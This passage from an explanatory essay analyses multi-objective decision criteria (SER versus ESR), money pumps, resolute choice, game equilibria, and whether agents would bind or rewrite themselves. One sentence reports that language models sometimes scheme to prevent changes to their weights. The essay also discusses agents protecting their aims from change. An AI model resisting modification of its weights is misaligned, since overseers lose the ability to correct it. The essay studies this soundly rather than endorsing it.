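| Sophisticated SER | (1,1) | (3.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 3.5) |
| Resolute SER | (3.9, −0.1) or (−0.1, 3.9) | (4,0) or (0,4) |
| ESR | (1,1) | (1,1) |

*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps because they never adopt a plan that they will later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that this is wrong under the usual definition, which counts an agent as money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. The payment of 0.5 is an example. The essay's author agreed and added a note saying that sophisticated choosers can be exploited in a way that resolute choosers cannot.

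Someone could answer that the sophisticated agent could never have carried out the coin plan without paying, since it could not trust itself to refuse the swap. Gustafsson accepts that paying is the rational choice for an agent with such preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, which are the only reason the agent can't trust itself to refuse.

### The dispute over resolute choice

*On The Independence Axiom* mainly argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. Hammond's argument derives the axiom from dynamic consistency together with separability of the future. According to the essay, dynamic consistency alone stops the trader, who profits only if the agent abandons its plan midway. An agent that keeps to its plans can therefore give up separability and violate independence without being exploited.

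The table supports this as far as the trader is concerned. The resolute agent buys the coin plan, keeps A after heads and never pays for anything it could have had for free. But it turns down (0.8, 0.8) while holding (3.9, −0.1), even though u, applied afresh, recommends the swap. A commenter on the essay called this leaving money on the table, and found it odd to treat one avoidable loss as a sign of irrationality and the other as acceptable.

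Whether the resolute agent does better than the naive agent that fell for the pump depends on the criterion. The resolute agent does worse on the utility of what each ends up with (ESR), at −0.1 against 0.8, but better on the utility of the average return (SER), at 1.9 against 0.8. So immunity to the pump can't settle the choice between SER and ESR. The resolute agent paid the trader only once, but that won't reassure a critic who cares about the utility of outcomes.

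Gustafsson asks how an agent manages to be resolute, and rejects all six answers he finds in the literature. Thornley's comment focuses on two of them, which form a dilemma. On the first, the agent keeps A although it now prefers S. Gustafsson considers that irrational, because the agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. Adopting the plan was better than not adopting it, but that doesn't justify keeping A, since the alternative on heads is to take S, not to go back to the start. On the second, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it comes to prefer A. The agent then escapes the trader, but only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit.

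The other four answers try to avoid this dilemma:

- The agent becomes unable to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson replies that making a plan does not remove the ability to break it. If the agent did have a way to bind itself, that would be a further option, and the trader could put a price on it.
- The agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. If it cares about steadfastness, Gustafsson argues, its ordinary preferences should already include this.
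- The outcomes record whether the agent kept its plan, and it prefers "A after keeping to the plan" to "S after breaking it". Gustafsson thinks that a past decision gives no reason to act once the reasons behind it have gone. Caring about not being pumped, for its own sake, amounts to honouring a sunk cost.
- The agent follows its plan unless it prefers something else. This could settle ties, but after heads the SER agent strictly prefers S.

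The essay's author answered the dilemma by saying that an agent may have a single preference throughout, for the best overall trajectory, and so neither act against its preference nor change it. His example is an investor who maximises long-run growth. Another commenter had already pointed out that this example is weak because any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan, including one that satisfies independence. The essay needs a case in which an agent that evaluated its remaining options afresh would depart from its plan.

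The SER agent is such a case. If it keeps scoring complete plans from the original starting point, then after heads, buying S back would lower its score from 1.9 to 0.35, because the average return would become (0.35, 2.35). It therefore prefers to keep A, as it would have before the toss. But its ranking of A and S now depends on what would have happened on tails. When it faces the same choice on its own, it ranks S above A.

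*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about Gustafsson's book, raises a related objection to his treatment of cyclic preferences. The post argues that an agent with a memory could look at the whole decision tree and choose accordingly. But the naive agent above already looks at the whole tree and remembers it, and still has no reason to take the tails branch into account once the coin has landed heads.

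Whether there is such a reason depends on the objectives. Gustafsson accepts that Machina's mother may rationally keep to the toss, but only because he counts fairness as part of the outcome, in which case she doesn't violate independence. An agent with many runs ahead of it also has a reason to keep A, because getting B in later runs can offset it. If the agent maximises the expected utility of its average return over the whole series, it is an expected utility maximiser, and the proof that no finite series of offers can pump an ESR agent also applies to it. An agent that pursues speed and safety on a single journey has neither reason, so Gustafsson's objections are strongest against it.

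Others hold that a rational agent may be exploitable. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because the rationality of actions is a local matter and not a global one. On this view, an agent could choose rationally at every step and still lose money overall. Rabinowicz also questions whether exploitability proves irrationality.

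*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* raises the practical problem of whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice. This is less of a problem for a machine that stores a policy and executes it.

### What a trader needs

The trader has to know the agent's utility function well enough to set fees it will accept, and has to know that the agent will reconsider after the toss. If the agent is instead resolute, it hands over S and a fee of 0.1 on each objective, worth (1.1, 1.1) in total, and keeps A or B, which average (2, 2). The trader then loses 0.9 on each objective on average, compared with a gain of 0.2 from a naive agent. At these fees, the scheme is profitable on average only if the chance of meeting a resolute agent is below about 18%. A trader who charges a first fee just below 1 risks less, because S and the fee together are worth nearly as much as the average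 of A and B.

The second offer must also come after the agent learns the result but before the returns are final. The trader must be able to supply A and B, or at least make the agent believe so. Many tasks don't allow such exchanges. In the fishing task, for example, there may be nobody at the river who can swap a catch for firewood.

To be made to pay for nothing, the agent must also decide again after the toss. An SER policy trained on whole episodes that include both offers doesn't decide again, so it can learn to refuse the second offer. But it may respond to offers it never encountered in training in ways that neither criterion recommends.

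An agent that the trader has pumped once may not keep falling for it. Gustafsson cites research by Arkes and colleagues, who found that people do not let others pump them continuously. He doesn't regard this as a problem for his argument, because he thinks people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the lesson of the money pump.

The agent can also waste resources without a trader. *Risk*, the chapter of course notes, stresses that the point of a money pump is that the agent follows a strategy when a strictly better one is available, not that it loses money. A robot that replans at every junction could use energy setting out on a risky route and then use more turning back. Likewise, nobody profits from the sophisticated chooser's slower trips in the Space Traders task. For most learning systems, this kind of loss is probably a more realistic concern than a trader who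 knows their utility functions precisely.

### Games between SER agents

An SER agent may also face other agents with their own utility functions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game with ordinary numerical payoffs has one if the players may randomise. His result also covers finite games between ESR agents, because replacing each payoff vector with its utility turns them into ordinary games. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves that games between SER agents may have no equilibrium.

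In their example, two agents each choose L, M or R, which count as 0, 1 and 2. Both agents receive the return vector (4 − t, t), where t is the sum of the two choices. The first agent's utility is the sum of the squares of its average returns, so it wants a lopsided result. The second agent's utility is the product of its average returns, so it wants a balanced one.

1. Whatever the first agent does, the second can choose odds that make t average exactly 2. That gives both agents (2,2), the second agent's ideal result, so it will accept nothing else.
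2. Whenever t averages 2, the first agent can switch to L or R for certain and move the average at least 1 away from 2. This raises its utility from 8 to at least 10.

One of them therefore always wants to change. This follows directly from violating independence. An agent that satisfies the axiom is willing to mix two equally good actions in whatever proportion gives the other player no reason to change. When the second agent plays M, the first scores L and R at 10 each but a coin toss between them at only 8, so it won't choose the coin toss.

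SER agents with the opposite attitude to mixing do not cause this problem. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues proved in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) that an equilibrium exists if every agent's utility function is continuous and quasi-concave. The smaller component and the product of positive returns both meet this condition. So an equilibrium exists whenever all the agents share the utility function that exposes an agent to the money pump above.

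Strictly convex utilities give no such guarantee. In a counterexample from Röpke and colleagues, both agents use the sum of squares as their utility. One wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Neither is willing to randomise, so they are easy to exploit if they are predictable. An opponent who foresaw the first agent's choice would hold it to a utility of 1, although mixing its actions evenly would guarantee it at least 1.125.

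Even when equilibria exist under both SER and ESR, the two criteria may have none in common. However, an SER equilibrium in which nobody randomises is always an ESR equilibrium. Röpke and colleagues also consider games in which the agents use different criteria. In one example, two residents share a small gym. One goes occasionally and judges each workout separately, while the other is an athlete who multiplies average cardio by average strength over many workouts. In equilibrium, the occasional visitor always runs. The athlete runs half the time and lifts weights the other half, averaging (2.5, 2.5) for a utility of 6.25. Doing the same exercise every time would give the athlete only 4.

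Rădulescu and colleagues also study a mediator who privately recommends an action to each agent. If the agents average over all possible recommendations before applying u, there may still be no stable arrangement. If each agent instead applies u after hearing its own recommendation, a stable arrangement can exist even in the game with L, M and R. In their solution, the mediator always recommends M to the second agent and recommends L to the first with probability 0.75 and R otherwise.

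That solution is stable against switching from one action to another, but not against randomising. The second agent scores 3.75 by following the recommendation and could score 4 by randomising evenly between M and R. Recommending L and R to the first agent with equal probability removes this incentive. The second agent then averages (2,2) by following the recommendation, and the first scores 10 whichever action the mediator recommends. Before hearing the recommendation, the first agent would score the same arrangement at 8 and prefer to play L every time. The agreement is stable because the first agent applies u afresh after the chance event, which is also what lets a trader pump the naive agent.

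*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) restores equilibrium in a similar way, by letting an agent randomise over its mixed strategies. The agent applies u to the average returns within each strategy, then averages the resulting utilities, as ESR does. With continuous utility functions, an equilibrium of this kind always exists. In the game with L, M and R, the first agent can toss a coin once between "always L" and "always R" while the second plays M, which gives them expected utilities of 10 and 3 respectively.

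A weaker definition of stability avoids the problem. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study multi-step games and require only that no agent can improve its average return on one objective without lowering it on another. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that each one is also a Nash equilibrium for agents that use some weighted sum with positive weights. But the definition can be very permissive. In the game with L, M and R, the two components always add up to 4, so every pair of strategies qualifies, although none would satisfy both SER agents.

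Much less is known about SER agents with nonlinear utilities in games with several steps, where they could change their plans partway through. According to *MOMAland* (2024), a set of test tasks for multi-objective learning with several agents, most research that assumes known utility functions has studied games without a sequence of states.

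## Would such an agent change itself?

A sophisticated SER agent foresees its changes of plan, so it has a reason to prevent them. In the coin tree, it expects to take S = (1,1) whichever way the coin lands, which scores 1. Its score would rise to 2 if a device bound it, before the toss, to the coin plan of taking A = (4,0) on heads and B = (0,4) on tails. The agent would give up any amount below 1 on each objective for the device, just as it would to cancel a trader's later offer of S.

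Naive and resolute SER agents would pay nothing, because both expect to follow the coin plan without the device, though the naive agent is wrong. An ESR agent would also pay nothing, because it would not change its plan. Binding is worth twice the probability of the coin's less likely side, so it is worth 1 for a fair coin, 0.5 if heads has probability ¾, and nothing if one side is certain.

An agent that can rewrite its own program could go further and replace its criterion. An obvious candidate is a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, which satisfies independence, so the agent would not need to bind itself.

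### A weighted sum that recommends the same plan

If the agent can randomise between policies and u rises whenever every component rises, then any policy that is best under SER also maximises some fixed weighted sum of the expected returns with non-negative weights.

1. Let C be the set of average return vectors that the agent's policies can achieve. Tossing a coin at the start between two policies, with any odds, gives an average on the line between theirs. So C contains the whole line between any two of its points, which means that it is convex.
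2. Let x* be the average return of the best policy under SER. No point of C exceeds x* on every objective, because such a point would have a higher utility.
3. Let D be the set of all vectors that do exceed x* on every objective. D is also convex, and it doesn't overlap with C. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights, not all zero, that give no point of C a higher weighted sum than any point of D.
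4. None of these weights is negative. Otherwise, one could raise the corresponding component of a point in D until its weighted sum fell below that of a point in C.
5. D contains points as close to x* as one likes, so no point of C has a higher weighted sum than x*.

The proof doesn't require u to be concave or even continuous, as long as a best policy exists. If u is smooth and its gradient at x* is nonzero, that gradient gives the weights. For example, if u is the product of the two averages and x* is (2,2), the weights are equal.

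Let the weights be w and 1 − w. With a fair coin, the weighted sum for A is at least as high as for S on heads if 4w is at least 1, and the sum for B is at least as high as for S on tails if 4(1 − w) is at least 1. Both conditions hold for any w from ¼ to ¾. An agent that adopts equal weights values A at 2 and S at 1 after heads, so it carries out the coin plan without needing a binding commitment.

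The result requires that policies may be random. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), linear weights can then find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives. If policies must be deterministic, linear weights can miss some of these. For example, an SER agent that cannot randomise among A, B and S picks S, which no linear weights would lead it to pick.

Now let heads have probability ¾. The best plan takes B on tails and A on heads with some probability a, which gives an average of (0.75 + 2.25a, 1.75 − 0.75a). The components are equal at a = ⅓, where both are 1.5. Since this plan sometimes takes A on heads and sometimes S, the weighted sum must value them equally. That requires 4w = 1, so the weights can only be (¼, ¾). They make the agent indifferent on heads:

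| Choice on heads, with B on tails | Average return | SER | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S | (0.75, 1.75) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A one time in three | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always A | (3, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent has to store the odds of one in three as well as the weights. With the weights alone, it could end up in the first or last row. Neither has a higher SER score than always taking S in the whole tree, so the agent would gain nothing by changing itself. Adjusting the weights slightly doesn't help, because that makes one of those two rows strictly best.

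The plan in the table mixes two policies that differ only in what they do on heads. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show a similar pattern for tasks judged by long-run average cost. The corners of the polytope of achievable averages correspond to deterministic policies, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in just one state. If the utility function increases whenever any single objective improves, the best policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

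### Two readings of the weights

One can take the result as reassuring. In a single known environment, an observer can describe an SER agent carrying out its best plan as maximising a single reward. If the agent adopts that reward, it satisfies independence and can keep behaving the same way there. On this reading, the violation lies in how the agent ranks plans it never follows.

But the weights depend on the odds. They are (¼, ¾) when the probability of heads is ¾ and (¾, ¼) when it is ¼, and no single pair works for both. If the agent adopts (¼, ¾) and then faces a coin with a ¼ probability of heads, it will always take B on tails, so its SER score will be at most 1, although 1.5 was possible.

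The weights also rank the other plans differently from SER. With a fair coin and equal weights, taking A on heads and S on tails scores 1.5, and always taking S scores 1. Under SER, the scores are 0.5 and 1. An agent that cannot find or carry out the best plan would therefore choose differently after the change. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, no other single reward would restore the original ranking.

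Even the best policies can be impossible to single out with one reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, but some goals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, may not. In their solution, one algorithm keeps adjusting the reward while another learns a policy for the current version, and the average of the policies approaches the optimum.

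In the tree with heads at ¾, the first weight would hover around ¼. When it is slightly higher, the agent takes A on heads, and the first objective gets ahead by 2 on average. The weight then falls, the agent takes S on heads, and the first objective drops behind by 1. The two effects balance when the agent takes A a third of the time, as SER recommends. No fixed weights produce this behaviour.

An outsider who tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour faces the same difficulty. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a ship's captain who can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, past dangerous waters worth −100. The captain is prone to mistakes and chooses a forgiving route to the port worth 5. Standard methods assume that the captain maximises expected reward. Under the true values, that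 would mean taking the direct route to the best port, so these methods rule the true values out. With the coin plan, an observer can find weights that fit, but learns only that the first weight lies between ¼ and ¾.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a related result, with a closer match to standard utility. It considers preferences that depend partly on what would have happened under the alternative decision. For choices between two options, and under mild conditions, some standard utility function gives the same recommendation as these preferences in every state of nature. The preferences still violate independence, because they rank the decisions they don't recommend differently from that function and also compare decisions across states. The match is weaker for an SER agent, because its weights have to change with the odds.

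### A couple who keep to Atlanta

Scott Garrabrant has argued that an agent can violate the independence axiom and have no reason to change itself. In a 2022 essay, he calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a geometric mean of several expected utilities. This is SER where u is a product, possibly a weighted one.

His example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose it if these were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes. Since that plan already gives Bob so much, they decide on Atlanta if there is no offer.

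In one set of utilities that fits the story, California is worth 3 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The couple ranks plans by the product of their expected utilities.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.6 | 8.4 | 30.24 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Boston beats Atlanta, but mixing each with the same 80% chance of California reverses the order, so the couple violates independence.

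Suppose the job offer doesn't come, and someone proposes to move them to Boston instead for a penny. Garrabrant's couple declines because they still count how well Bob would have done in California. They would have paid if California had never been a possibility. Garrabrant also imagines that they had never thought about a fallback until the job disappeared. Even then, they might follow the plan they would have made beforehand.

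One commenter replied that the couple could satisfy independence by including the job offer in the outcome, so that "Atlanta after no offer" has a different value from "Atlanta after an offer". This works for the 80% case, but with the utilities above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of an offer was above ⅛. At 10%, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 15.96 and the plan with Boston scores 16.5, so the couple should fall back on Boston. The outcome must therefore include the odds as well as the result, and independence then rules out very little.

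Another objection is that Bob could pay Alice to agree to Boston, which might leave both better off than keeping to Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate. He assumes they can't, and chose such a big decision as his example because compensation would be difficult.

Others, citing Harsanyi, objected that the couple has a procedure for settling disagreements, not a preference. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. He also thinks individuals can reasonably treat their own competing preferences the same way. This is harder to defend, because one person's competing tastes, such as those for speed and safety, have no claims of their own.

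### Choosing a policy before looking

Garrabrant's broader argument is about updateless agents, which choose a policy in advance, with an action for each thing they might observe, and don't revise it after observing. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he writes that every argument he knows for expected utility assumes that agents do update, meaning that they stop caring about possible worlds once they observe that they aren't in them. He thinks systems that understand themselves and can easily modify themselves will become updateless, and he sees no good reason why they should then satisfy independence.

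The essay draws a stronger conclusion, that the most reflectively stable agents may be exactly those that violate the axiom. A reflectively stable agent wouldn't choose to replace its own way of deciding. The value of binding supports part of this conclusion, because a sophisticated SER agent has a reason to become updateless, and Hammond's argument doesn't apply to it once it has given up separability. But an ESR agent takes S in the coin tree whether it is updateless or not, so it is at least as stable there. Updatelessness can protect an SER agent from its own changes of plan, but that doesn't give any agent a reason to adopt SER. Garrabrant's claim is also weaker than the essay's, since he holds only that rational agents need not have a utility function.

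An agent that satisfies independence can also have a reason to bind itself. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands on one side, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands on the other, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an agent that maximises expected money wants to commit to it before the toss. Once the coin has landed on the losing side, the agent gains nothing by paying. In this case the agent's policy for one side of the coin affects what it receives on the other, whereas in the coin tree, taking A on heads doesn't change the return on tails. The two are connected there only by the way SER scores the plan.

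Expected utility maximisers might even build a successor that violates independence. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, describes two AIs that consider merging. One wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, the other wants the same for staples, and neither values any smaller share. A merged agent that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI whose goal was slightly less likely to succeed would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that prefers an even chance of each goal. A commenter suggested the simpler solution of tossing a coin first and then building an agent that maximises the winner's utility. That successor satisfies independence, but the plan only works if the loser of the toss cannot back out.

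We do not know whether intelligent agents in general tend towards satisfying the axioms. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an essay from 2024, raises the question because language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. It asks whether nearly any mind would end up this way once it was smart enough, or whether the models are imitating what people have predicted about AI. Such behaviour is weak evidence about independence, because an SER agent that binds itself also protects its aims from change, even though it violates the axiom.

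### When both branches are real

Dai arrived at updateless decision theory partly through a puzzle about independence. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), he argues that the axiom makes sense when an agent is unsure which possible world is actual, because what happens in worlds that aren't actual should not matter. It makes less sense when the uncertainty is indexical, meaning that the agent doesn't know where or when it is within a world, because then the other possibilities are real too.

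In his example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you press C. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you don't know which. You succeed with probability ½ if you both press A or both press B, but for certain if you both press C. From inside the room, though, C looks like a coin toss between "I get A" and "I get B", and independence rules out preferring a toss to both of its prizes.

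Dai points out that the conflict disappears if an outcome describes what happens to both people. C then leads to "one of each" for certain, and the probability of being the original doesn't matter. So the example shows that an agent can't evaluate its own branch separately when another branch is just as real, not that preferences over whole worlds must violate independence. This limit on separate evaluation also applies to an SER agent with many runs ahead of it, but not to one on a single car journey.

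In the comments, Vladimir Nesov extended the argument to every kind of uncertainty, on the grounds that possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a coin decides which of two agents will exist, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Each expects 1½ units if both agree to serve the other, but only ½ a unit if both serve themselves. Another commenter objected that such a trade is impossible because nothing an agent does in one world can change what happens in the other. The trade does require each agent to have good reason to think the other would do its part. A goal such as safety on a single journey isn't an agent and can't do its part, so this argument doesn't help the SER agent in that case.

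Dai has since said that the discussion contributed to updateless decision theory, which he wrote up two months later. His version kept expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts as a placeholder until someone found the right treatment, and as far as he knows, nobody has.

### Which moment and which odds

An agent judges whether to bind itself by the outcomes still possible at that moment. Before the toss, binding itself to the coin plan raises the SER agent's score from 1 to 2. After heads, binding itself to the plan it would have made lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the coin has landed, it will therefore lock in S and, from then on, keep its plans about later coins. The value of binding doesn't support Garrabrant's suggestion that the couple follow a plan they never made. That suggestion needs the further principle that the odds of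 an event still count after the event has been settled.

There may also be several earlier moments to choose from. Suppose a coin is biased and lands one way with probability 0.9. The agent at first considers heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side, then learns that it is heads, and then sees the coin land heads. The SER plan depends on which of these moments the agent judges it from:

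| Moment from which the agent judges the plan | Probability of taking A on heads |
|---|---|
| Before it learns the bias | 1 |
| After it learns the bias, before the toss | 1/9 |
| After the coin lands heads | 0 |

In the first row, the agent considers heads and tails equally likely overall, so the coin plan averages (2,2), and no plan scores higher. At the second moment, the same plan averages (3.6, 0.4) and scores 0.4, which is worse than always taking S. The best plan at that point scores 1.2. An ESR agent takes S in all three cases.

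One of Dai's commenters asked from which moment an agent is supposed to optimise. A program that loses $100 by printing "1" should print "0", while a program that has equal chances of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 by printing "1" should print "1". These are different problems, and the commenter saw no need for one program to be best in both. Nesov answered that whatever an agent can decide after the news, it can also write into its earlier policy as a conditional instruction. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent should use the earlier odds to choose its policy.

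An agent that commits to the coin plan because it wrongly assumes the coin is fair may do worse than one that never commits. The plan scores four times the probability of the less likely side, so it beats always taking S only if that probability is above ¼.

### What the plan does not cover

A stable SER agent can keep to its plan only if it remembers more than what has happened. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies preferences that depend on a record of the past. One of its axioms is a form of dynamic consistency. If one continuation is at least as good as another after every possible event, given the updated record, it must also be at least as good beforehand.

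An SER agent's initial ranking can't satisfy this axiom in the tree with a fair coin, whatever the record contains:

1. Suppose that after heads the agent ranks A at least as high as S. Then taking A on heads and S on tails must be at least as good beforehand as always taking S. SER scores these plans at 0.5 and 1.
2. Suppose that it ranks S at least as high as A instead. Then taking S on heads and B on tails must be at least as good beforehand as the coin plan. SER scores these at 0.5 and 2.

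So its preference after heads has to depend on what it would have done on tails, which is part of its plan but not of its past.

This causes trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent discovers an unforeseen option with a certain return of (2.5, 2.5). A stored list of actions doesn't include it. An agent that applies u afresh prefers the new option, which scores 2.5 against 0 for A. An agent with fixed weights takes the new option if the first weight is below ⅝ and keeps A if it is above ⅝, although all weights between ¼ and ¾ led to the same plan in the original tree.

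An agent that scores whole plans from the original starting point has a stranger problem, because its choice between (4,0) and (2.5, 2.5) depends on what it believes it would have found had the coin landed tails. If it assumes it would have taken B on tails, accepting the new option gives an average of (1.25, 3.25) and a score of 1.25, so it keeps A and its score of 2. If it assumes it would have been offered the new option on tails too and accepted it, the plan scores 2.5, so it accepts.
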